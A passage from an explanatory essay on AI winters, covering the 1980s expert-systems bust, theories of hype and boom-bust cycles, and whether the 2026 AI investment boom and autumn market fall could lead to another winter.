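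Roland and Shiman pay close attention to such personalities. *ARPA and SCI* criticises them for this, arguing that no manager could have made expert systems work on that scale. The review is persuasive about the general shell, since both companies had struggled with it before Schwartz arrived. It explains less about the timing, because another director might have given the companies a few more years or kept the vehicle. DARPA eventually moved its computing effort towards "grand challenges" in scientific and numerical calculation, and in Roland and Shiman's words its leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet".

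### What survived the winter

Speech recognition did better than DARPA had planned. The aim was a system that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, from any speaker and with moderate background noise. Such systems were running by the end of Strategic Computing. They relied on statistics rather than on rules from experts. Given a recording, the program looks for the words W that make

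P(sound | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and researchers estimated it from recordings. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which they estimated by counting word sequences in text. "Turn right" and "turn write" sound the same, so the first factor can't separate them. If "right" follows "turn" 200 times in the text for every time that "write" does, the program chooses "right". Nobody has to write a rule of grammar, and the estimates improve with more examples.

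Older methods also found uses. DARPA funded DART, a planning program that the US military used to organise transport for the Gulf War of 1991. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART had paid back thirty years of the agency's spending on AI within a few months. *ARPA and SCI* traces the claim to him and notes that it might equally show how inefficient the military's planning had been. Reis was also praising his own agency, so the exact claim deserves some doubt, though DART was clearly useful. In 1994 the US Department of Commerce estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million, which suggests that customers had not abandoned the technology.

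Many researchers stopped calling their work artificial intelligence and described it as machine learning, pattern recognition or data mining. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, IBM denied on its website that the machine was artificial intelligence.

This renaming makes the length and depth of the winter hard to measure. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, partly because by 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in Google's collection of digitised books less than a third as often as at its peak. But the phrase would have become rarer even if the same people had continued the same work under other names. He also notes that AI researchers won no Turing Award between 1995 and 2010, which is better evidence of low prestige but weak evidence of how much research was done. AI had become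 more secure in universities. In 1991 the main American computing societies published a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten subjects every computer science student should cover. Haigh accepts that the book count probably understates how well teaching and research held up.

The winter also did not reach every country. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh cites an article by Y. Shin on Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and the "spring" of Korean AI research. English-language histories have treated AI almost entirely as an American and British subject, so it is not yet known how many other countries avoided the winter.

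Neural network research had begun to revive in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections. The standard AI textbooks of the time omitted the approach or dismissed it in a sentence or two, so the expert-systems crash did not discredit it directly. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small network to steer Navlab from camera images. The same year Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used its successors to read cheques.

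Interest in neural networks faded again in the late 1990s, this time because other statistical methods were easier to train and often gave better results on the small datasets then available. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the few who persisted. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research agreed to fund a programme under Hinton that brought the scattered researchers together. Its grants were small, but they helped keep the work going until the ImageNet contest of 2012.

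## What turns a boom into a winter

According to Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, people who spoke of an AI winter in 1984 meant a chain reaction in which AI researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts and serious research ends. Serious research has never ended, and the description doesn't explain why the researchers become pessimistic. Other writers start earlier, with researchers who promise too much to get money and small successes that make the promises look reasonable. In their account, a few sponsors pay for nearly all the research until an outside review finds that it has fallen short, and other funders then copy the decision to stop. The historical cases support some parts of this chain much better than others.

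### Promises and threats

Some of the boldest promises about AI came at the very start. The usual evidence that promises grow is Hans Moravec's recollection that researchers who had disappointed DARPA promised it even more the next time. But according to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), in 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell told a society with close ties to the military that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to alert the country's leaders to what was coming. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but thirty years later than they had predicted.

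Garvey thinks these forecasts persuaded ARPA to fund AI. They may have helped, but some military money would probably have reached AI anyway, since military agencies supplied about 80% of US federal research money in the 1950s, according to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Moravec remembered later proposals promising more than earlier ones, but only a comparison of the proposals could show whether they did.

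After the cuts of the 1970s, AI researchers' promises no longer had much influence in Washington. Garvey argues that Edward Feigenbaum instead used a threat from Japan. In 1981 Feigenbaum gave a speech in Tokyo praising Japan's Fifth Generation project and calling for international cooperation, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. Joseph Weizenbaum, creator of the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out in 1983 that Simon and Newell had claimed nearly the same abilities for their own machines 25 years earlier. The threat was still as effective as a promise at raising money. One person at a conference on DARPA's Strategic Computing programme said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

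But exaggeration alone doesn't ruin a field. Haigh notes that people were also too optimistic about computer graphics and computer communication in the same years, and that those fields eventually did more than anyone had forecast. AI's central promises stayed unmet for longer.

### Four reasons to mistake a small success for a large one

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the overconfidence to four fallacies. She finds all four among experts as well as journalists.

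People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems". Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The history of AI has many similar cases. Researchers hoped that the methods in SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing toy blocks, would lead to general language understanding. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks.

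They also assume that whatever people find easy is easy for machines. Andrew Ng wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, then or soon. Mitchell replies that quick judgements feel easy only because we don't notice how much knowledge they require. DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains for AI, but Gary Marcus thought charades would be far harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

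Names mislead people too. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained about researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in tests with names like "reading comprehension". A program can score well on one by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people.

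The remaining fallacy, in Mitchell's view, is that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Her example is Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the largest networks had billions of connections and the brain had trillions, but "the hardware people will fix that". She believes human intelligence is closely connected to emotions, a sense of self and common sense, so she doubts that Bostrom's superintelligent paperclip maker is possible.

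The first three fallacies fit the historical cases well, but the fourth doesn't explain much about the winters. Translation programs and expert systems lacked everyday knowledge, but nobody has shown that they needed bodies to get it, and language models have since picked up a good deal of it from text. Mitchell's list of hard tasks is also out of date, since she put conversation among the hardest challenges for machines in mid-2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. People make these mistakes in good years and bad, so the fallacies can explain why expectations rise too high but not why they collapse in a particular year.

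Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) add a mathematical reason in *A Brief History of AI*. Early programs solved toy problems, and researchers assumed that bigger problems would only take faster computers with more memory. They learned otherwise when they applied complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires. Most of the central problems in AI belonged to classes for which nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. This is a more exact version of James Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, and it helps explain why a winter came when it did, because the theory was new in the 1970s.

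### Sponsors and their reviewers

Relying on one sponsor makes a funding cut more damaging, but not more likely. Early AI depended on a few rich sponsors, above all the US Defense Department, which War on the Rocks describes as the country's largest funder of advanced computer science from the early 1960s. The department's research agency, ARPA, also paid for computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet, and neither had a winter.

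Two of the cuts followed reviews, ALPAC's on translation and Lighthill's in Britain. Mitchell mentions a third review, as negative as Lighthill's, which a body called the American Study Group wrote for the US Defense Department. (Toosi and colleagues wrongly describe the ALPAC and Lighthill reports as aimed mainly at neural networks.) In the 1980s there was no such public report, only the judgement of Jack Schwartz, DARPA's new computing director.

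ALPAC's sponsors and the British research council both had doubts before they asked for a review. A review may therefore be more a sign that the sponsor is already thinking of ending funding than a cause of a winter, though a negative review makes ending it much easier.

Funders copied each other during the 1980s boom. Japan's project helped to prompt the American and British ones, and Garvey writes that the size of the American programme inspired an even larger European one, ESPRIT, at $1.5 billion over five years. Toosi and colleagues date the consortium MCC to 1982, so Garvey overstates the influence of Feigenbaum's 1983 book when he describes MCC as a response to it.

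The evidence that funders copied each other's cuts is poor. Haigh doubts that Lighthill's report had much effect abroad, and South Korea increased its spending while American companies were failing. Several governments did reduce their support at around the same time, but their programmes of five or ten years had also started around then, so they would have ended together even if no government had paid attention to the others.

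### Several conditions at once

James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) that the winter of the 1980s came from three developments that happened to coincide. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a guide to talking to journalists about language technology, summarises his argument. First, the US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, but the field felt the cuts only five to ten years later because projects already approved continued. Second, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Third, computers that could run AI programs became much cheaper, which upset the established order in research.

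Hendler's point about hardware fits best, because cheap workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. The point about disowned successes is plausible. XCON already no longer seemed new at the 1984 panel, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. But researchers may have abandoned expert systems because the systems were disappointing their buyers, in which case Hendler has cause and effect reversed.

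His point about funding is the weakest, because five to ten years after the cuts of the mid-1970s is roughly 1979 to 1985, when funding was returning in large amounts.

Wilson concedes that judging whether Hendler's conditions hold at any given time is partly subjective. Judging whether a winter is under way is also partly subjective. Hendler was asking in 2008 how to avoid another winter, while Haigh counts that year as part of the previous one.

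### The Gartner curve

Business writers often treat boom and disappointment as the normal course of any new technology. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, which the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. It has five phases. A breakthrough attracts attention (the innovation trigger), and early successes lead people to expect too much (the peak of inflated expectations). Projects fail and investors leave (the trough of disillusionment). The survivors learn what the technology is good for (the slope of enlightenment), and it comes into ordinary use (the plateau of productivity). Gartner tells clients that the method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time" and offers it as a guide to when to invest.

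Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain that the curve is the sum of a bell-shaped curve of excitement and an S-shaped curve of how well the technology works. The sum dips only while excitement is falling faster than the technology is improving. If the technology improves quickly there is no trough, and if it never works there is no recovery, so the famous shape is one of several possible shapes.

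Technologies in AI's history have followed different paths. Machine translation went through something like the full cycle of boom, collapse and recovery, though its trough lasted decades. Sales of Lisp machines collapsed and never recovered. Relational databases grew into a huge business without a comparable collapse. Interest in neural networks has peaked at least three times.

Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have also raised high expectations more than once. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article which warned that a company that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, the article's author wrote that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted that agents would take over the logic of business software.

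Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that AI is many overlapping hype cycles rather than one. This is more realistic but harder to test, since anyone who can choose the number, height and dates of the curves can fit almost any history. They also collected 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs, put them on a scale from −10 to +10 and combined them. The combined chart shows a winter from about 1995 to 2010. But the original charts are mostly drawings of how people remember the period, and at least one is adapted from another in the set. None shows the boom during those years in research on the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that programs could reason about them.

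### A mathematical model of boom and bust

In *Toward a new AI winter?* (February 2026), Roman and Bertolotti propose a model in which collapses happen without any bad review or failed promise. They describe each technology by four quantities that change over time.

| Quantity | Rate of change | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, x | bz − dx | Investment adds to supply, which otherwise runs down |
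| Demand, y | ry(1 − y/u) − αxy | Demand grows towards the market's capacity and falls as buyers get what they want |
| Investment, z | αxy − cz | Sales attract investment, which otherwise dwindles |
| Market capacity, u | σ · max(0, Σ(yₖ − y)) | Capacity grows when related technologies (k) are in greater demand |

The letters b, c, d and r stand for fixed rates. The two parameters that matter most are α, which sets how strongly sales attract investment, and σ, which sets how fast growth in one technology spreads to its neighbours.

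With a single technology and a capacity fixed at 100, the outcome depends on α. Below 0.001, there is too little investment and supply dies out. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market reaches a steady state. Above that, it goes through regular booms and busts indefinitely, because investment takes time to turn into supply. Supply keeps growing after it has met most of the demand, so sales and investment fall, and supply then shrinks until demand recovers. In the steady state, unmet demand is cd/(αb). With the paper's values, this is about 20 at the upper threshold, so cycles begin when only about a fifth of the market's capacity remains unmet.

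Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies, each to about five others. With α at 0.001, this market settles if σ is also 0.001 but becomes chaotic if σ is 0.005. The formula for a single technology suggests why. Its thresholds are inversely proportional to capacity, so a market five times as large starts to cycle at about a fifth of the investment rate. Fast diffusion enlarges the market until the threshold for cycling falls below the current investment rate.

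Chaotic here means that the cycles are irregular and tiny differences at the start become large. When the two researchers ran the model twice with starting values 0.01 apart, the gap between the runs grew roughly as e^(0.001t), or tenfold in about 2,300 units of the model's time. The chaos eventually ends when demand falls to zero. Their results show that either high investment or high diffusion alone is enough to cause this, although they describe both together in their conclusion. Markets in which a few technologies have most of the connections become unstable sooner.

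Roman and Bertolotti acknowledge that they chose their model's numbers to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to data. They also acknowledge that the model gives no dates and leaves out shocks from outside the market, and that the winter of the 1980s had intellectual causes too. They consider a new winter "structurally plausible" but not inevitable. Their main real-world comparison is with the boom and bust in sales of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that were widely traded around 2021, and it rests on how similar the graphs look.

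Two further omissions matter more for AI. Investment responds only to sales, so the model can't describe a military agency that pays for years of research with nothing to sell. Market capacity can never shrink, so the model also can't describe a technology that proves less useful than people thought, which is a large part of what happened to expert systems. The policy advice is also awkward, because Roman and Bertolotti recommend open standards and more sharing of knowledge, but faster diffusion is one of the two things that cause chaos in their model. They answer that sharing helps if it spreads connections widely instead of concentrating them in a few places. The model shows that overinvestment can produce a crash by itself, but not how often it has.

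### How little two cases prove

Suppose every AI boom has the same unknown probability p of ending in a bust, and that before looking at history we consider all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. If n booms have all ended in busts, the probability that the next one will is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Two busts out of two therefore give an estimate of 3/4. The probability that p is below q is q³, so the middle 90% of the distribution runs from the cube root of 0.05 to the cube root of 0.95.

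| Booms counted | Chance that the next ends in a bust | 90% range for p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.05–0.95 |
| The 1980s only | 2/3 | 0.22–0.97 |
| The 1960s–70s and the 1980s | 3/4 | 0.37–0.98 |
| Those two, and South Korea as a boom without a bust | 3/5 | 0.25–0.90 |

If Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a winter, the second row applies, and its estimate differs by only one sixth from the estimate under complete ignorance. The history moves the estimate in the direction most people would expect, but it rules out little except great confidence that a boom will last.

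Counting more cases doesn't improve the estimate much. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major winters and at least eight smaller episodes. By Laplace's rule of succession, eight busts out of eight would give a 9/10 chance that the next boom ends in a bust. But several of those entries describe the same cuts in the early 1970s, and a list of busts leaves out the booms that didn't end in one.

With so few cases, people can also find whatever pattern they look for. Chauvet sees a 30-year cycle, with waves of criticism in 1958, 1988 and 2018. But by Chauvet's own account, his main example of the first wave, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, began his attacks in the early 1960s, which makes the first interval closer to 25 years.

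More fundamentally, the booms may be too different to count together. Military and intelligence agencies paid for most AI research in the 1960s, while much of the money in the 1980s came from companies and investors. A government agency can end a field's funding with one decision, whereas a company loses its customers one at a time and can change its product to keep them. If such differences decide the outcome, a boom with new funders and new products is the first of its kind, and the top row of the table applies.

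### Conditions to look for

The conditions below recurred before past collapses in AI funding, and readers can check whether they hold at another time. They don't prove that a collapse is coming, because some of them also held in fields that kept their funding. Missed targets are not among them, since DARPA lost interest in both its speech recogniser Harpy and its self-driving vehicle after they had met their targets.

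| Condition | Machine translation, 1966 | AI laboratories, 1970s | Expert systems and DARPA, late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer sponsors pay for most of the work | Yes | Yes, at the laboratories that suffered cuts | For much US research, but not for the companies |
| The system does much worse on ordinary material than in demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside its narrow speciality |
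| It costs more than the alternative once correction and upkeep are included | Yes | Nothing was on sale | Probably for many buyers, but not for DEC |
| The intended users don't want the result or can't use it | Mostly, though some scientists were satisfied | Yes for Harpy | Yes for the army and the vehicle |
| The sponsor has asked an outsider or a new manager whether to continue | Yes, ALPAC | Yes, Lighthill in Britain and George Heilmeier at DARPA | Yes, Schwartz |
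| A new law or a budget cut limits what the sponsor can spend | No clear sign | Yes, in the US | Yes |

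## Whether the present boom could end in another winter

People have predicted the end of the current AI boom several times since it began in 2012. Michael Jordan, for example, expected a "big-data winter" by 2019 at the latest. More warnings came between 2018 and 2020, when self-driving cars fell behind schedule. Musk had promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, postponed the taxi service it had planned for 2019. In May 2018, two months after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a blog post called "AI Winter Is Well On Its Way". In January 2020 the BBC asked whether a winter was about to begin, and some researchers preferred to call it an autumn. Five months later OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to outside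 developers.

Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars were years from being ready. But he was wrong to treat them as a measure of the whole field, because companies that had lost patience with cars could still invest in language models.

One year of falling investment is not enough to identify a winter. Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in AI dropped by about 27% worldwide in 2022, the first fall in a decade. Interest rates were rising that year, and start-ups of every kind struggled to raise money. Investors returned after ChatGPT came out that November.

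According to NDTV Profit (2026), the first mainstream commentator to call AI a bubble was Joshua Brown of Ritholtz Wealth Management, in February 2023. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia then rose about elevenfold, from $22 to a high of $244. Anyone who sold Nvidia because of his article missed that gain, but the rise doesn't refute him, because a bubble can grow for years before it bursts.

### Where the money comes from

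Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and their chips. That was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

These companies are very profitable, but they no longer pay for everything out of profits. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that a rising share of the spending comes from borrowing. The Bank of England estimates that the big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that this is over twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from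 companies with good credit ratings. The $305 billion equals roughly two-fifths of the four companies' planned capital spending, though the two figures may not cover the same companies.

The developers of AI models are growing fast, but their spending is growing faster. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about half of the nine-month total and 47% more than in the second quarter, according to *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026).

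For the same quarter, DonanımHaber's *170 yıllık finans tarihi incelendi*, a second-hand Turkish source, reports a net loss of $23.29 billion, which implies costs of about $40 billion. Israel National News puts quarterly spending on infrastructure and computing at only about $5 billion, so most of the costs must be for other things. These may include non-cash charges, such as shares for employees. The loss is therefore poor evidence of how quickly Anthropic is using up its cash.

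DonanımHaber also reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to long-term spending on data centres and computing. That is about thirteen times its annual revenue, which is about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue continues to grow very quickly.

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it has not yet sold shares to the public. In October, a Reuters source said OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion and should reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported in September that annualized revenue was already close to $70 billion.

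Some of the money invested returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come in from outside the two companies. The arrangement works if the developer's customers eventually pay enough to cover the chips. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

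Anthropic's share sale is a mild example. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists seven technology companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, and the others were AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Several of the seven sell chips or computing that Anthropic needs to expand. But the public offering raised $81.3 billion, so about three-quarters of the total came from ordinary investors.

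### Compared with the 1980s

Anthropic and its shareholders raised about $100 billion in one week. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost $1 billion over ten years, which is less than a thirtieth of that sum even after adjusting for inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in as much money roughly every five days as the US government's 1994 estimate of the world's annual AI market.

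The source of the money matters at least as much as the amount. No single official can cut off Anthropic or OpenAI the way Jack Schwartz cut off two of DARPA's contractors, because both companies have millions of users and several rich backers. But private funding is more exposed to a panic than DARPA's was, because bondholders expect their money back and many of them can lose confidence in the same week.

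The most common reason for thinking that this boom is different is that AI now has paying customers. That is a good reason, but companies paid for expert systems too, and many stopped when they found out how much the systems cost to maintain. Goldman Sachs analysts found that about two-thirds of executive teams at large American companies discussed AI in their latest results, but most gave no specific evidence that it had made them more productive (ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These customers may be gaining more than they can measure, or they may still be experimenting, in which case they could quickly stop paying.

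### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and then began to fall. The worst day early in the decline was 5 November, after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. The broader S&P 500 index lost 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Nvidia was down 9% and its rival AMD 15% during the day.

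Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later, on 19 November. Investors who had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October were by then discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, The Paypers reported. The company nevertheless sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Within a week they had fallen to $73.85 at one point.

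| Share or index | Date | Fall | Measured from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq composite | 20 November | About 18% | October record | NDTV Profit; ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) |
| Philadelphia chip index | 25 November | Over 43% | June record | CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) |
| Alphabet | 25 November | About 35% | Middle of the year | CNA |
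| Anthropic | 25 November | 11% | Offer price | CNA |
| Nasdaq composite | 4 December | About 12% | October record | La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026) |

The figures for 25 November are the day's lows, and prices recovered most of their losses by evening. Two days earlier, the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, had gained more than 6% (EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026)). The gain followed Jensen Huang's unexpected return as head of Nvidia. On 4 December the Nasdaq composite fell 2.4%. STL.News' *Stock Market Closing Report* (2026) linked the fall partly to a news report on OpenAI's performance against its own revenue targets. The composite was still 4.1% higher than at the start of the year.

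The losses were uneven. In November, Amazon and Meta barely moved and Alphabet slipped 2.4%, while Nvidia lost more than a quarter of its value and Nebius, which rents out computing power, lost 45%. These figures come from *黃仁勳復職也沒用？*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. Investors apparently trusted companies with other sources of profit and sold those that depend on continued construction. Lenders made the same distinction. Bonds from CoreWeave, which also rents out computing power, yielded almost 18% on 25 November, according to CNA, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX against default reached a record.

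Whether shares were still expensive depends on the measure. 聯合新聞網 reports that the world's technology shares cost less than 13 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year, the lowest ratio since 2012. Yet Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank still considered share valuations "stretched". These views can both be right, because the ratio depends on a profit forecast. A $130 share has a ratio of 13 if the company is expected to earn $10 a share, but if it earns only $5, the ratio was really 26. The low ratio therefore reassures only people who believe the profit forecasts, which investors were doubting.

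Before the fall, The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* had compared the prices of large American companies with their average earnings over the previous ten years, rather than with forecast profits. By that measure, they had been more expensive only in 1999 and 2000.

### A 97% chance of a bubble

In the same weeks, newspapers reported that researchers had put the probability of an AI bubble at 97%. Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, of London Business School and the University of Cambridge, had used language models to read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, going back to 1843. The models picked out the articles about financial markets and scored each for five signs of excess:

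- strong stories about why prices would rise
- warnings from regulators
- excessive risk-taking
- worries that prices were too high
- reports of euphoria

The researchers combined the scores into a monthly index and compared it with 22 bubbles in ten countries, from the British railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008. Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026) gives the main results.

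On average, press articles implied a 20% chance of a severe crash within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time. The researchers therefore looked at whether warnings were more frequent than usual. Their preferred model gave 97% for September 2026. Two alternative models, which weight the signs differently, gave about 40%, but many headlines left them out.

The size of this disagreement is a reason to doubt the higher figure, and so is the index's record. If one picks a bubble month and an ordinary month at random, the index is higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (For the dot-com bubble the rate was 94%, which Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, gives as the probability of a bubble at that time.)

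A rough calculation suggests that 40% is much easier to believe than 97%. Suppose that one month in ten belongs to a bubble, so the odds before looking at the index are 1 to 9. A probability of 97% means odds of about 32 to 1, so the September reading would have to be about 290 times as likely in a bubble month as in an ordinary one. For 40%, it would have to be only six times as likely. If the index follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of month, a 74% success rate means that the two averages are just 0.9 standard deviations apart. The September reading would then have to be almost seven standard deviations above the ordinary average to justify 97%, but only about two and a half to justify 40%. The researchers' model may not work this way.

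The researchers acknowledge that the language models had been trained on text about past crashes, which may have influenced how they scored old articles. A model trained on accounts of the October 1929 crash may detect warnings in an article from that August that a reader at the time would have missed. This would make the index perform better on past bubbles than on new ones. The index also risks being circular, because an article that discusses whether AI is a bubble can raise it.

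Even a correct reading doesn't show when prices will fall. Portfolio reports that warning signs often appeared months or years before the peak. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* describes another study, in which talk of a bubble in Yahoo's shares grew about a year before they peaked in the dot-com boom. By the time the shares collapsed, the press was discussing a bubble about half as often. The best-supported finding is only that the Nasdaq usually did worse in the one to two years after the index rose, even after the researchers allowed for inflation, interest rates and how expensive shares already were.

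### Shares, buildings and research

The bubble study is about share prices, but data centre construction could also slow, and companies could cut research. Only a sharp fall in research funding would be a winter like those that followed ALPAC's report and the failure of expert systems.

Share prices had already fallen by December. Construction was in doubt but had not collapsed. Reuters reported that UBS analysts estimated possible pauses put at risk about 30% of the computing capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. Losing that capacity would slow growth, but existing data centres would keep running. The pauses could also have little to do with disappointment in AI, because local voters may block a data centre they don't want nearby even if the technology works well. A slowdown imposed by voters would not be an AI winter, even if it had much the same effect on researchers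 waiting for computing time.

Anthropic, the company with the most detailed accounts, was not yet short of research money. It expected to receive about $104.8 billion from its share sales after fees, according to Observer. Even if its whole third-quarter loss had been cash, this would cover about thirteen months of losses at that rate, and the money would probably last longer.

The three are connected, though. A developer that cannot sell shares at a good price must borrow money or cut spending, and lenders charge more when shares have fallen. Expensive loans prevent some data centres from being built, which leaves researchers with less computing power to test their ideas. Shares in SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 14% in Tokyo before the American market opened on 25 November, which CNA took as a sign that OpenAI might find it harder to raise money. A fall in share prices could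 therefore lead to a winter if it continued after developers ran out of cash.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble is more likely to spread between parts of the financial system. On 26 November, the bank found that the effects of such trouble across markets had been limited.

### What the dot-com crash supports

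Both sides cite the collapse of internet shares after 2000. The Nasdaq composite lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The British MP Chi Onwurah was then an engineer at a company that made equipment for high-speed networks. She recalls in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* that the company often gave customers the money to buy its products. Everyone got paid as long as the boom continued. When it ended, her employer went bankrupt, as did the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom. The equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their value.

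Onwurah sees the same circular financing in AI and cites an estimate that the industry needs more than $2.5 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to justify its spending. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $120 billion a year. Cloud companies and others also earn money from AI, so the two won't have to supply the full amount, but doing so would require their revenue to more than double every year for four years. Although Anthropic's revenue recently grew thirteenfold in a year, few companies of that size have ever doubled their sales four years in a row.

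NDTV Profit argues that AI differs from most bubbles because companies are spending on real equipment and reporting real profits, whereas a typical bubble consists of investors bidding up prices. That description of a bubble fits the internet shops of 1999, but the telecoms companies Onwurah described had also borrowed heavily to build real networks. The cables worked, but the companies went bankrupt because too few people were paying to use them yet.

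Optimists' best argument from the dot-com comparison is that the internet kept growing through the crash, and survivors including Google and Amazon became some of the richest companies in the world. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 97% figure also make this point, and see no contradiction between a bubble in AI shares and a genuine technological revolution. AI itself benefited from the recovery, because ImageNet's photographs came from the web. However, an AI crash might leave less behind. Cable laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, but a data centre's chips become outdated in a few years, so the lasting assets would be mainly buildings and power connections.

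The crash did hurt research in some places. Bell Laboratories, where Yann LeCun had trained a network to read postcodes, belonged to Lucent by then and shrank along with it. An AI developer that depends on selling new shares could shrink in the same way, while Google or Microsoft could keep paying for research with profits from their other businesses. The economist Paul Krugman expects that the bursting of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than followed the dot-com boom, with high unemployment for several years. A recession would also reduce the profits of companies like Google and Microsoft, and the tax revenue that pays for university research.

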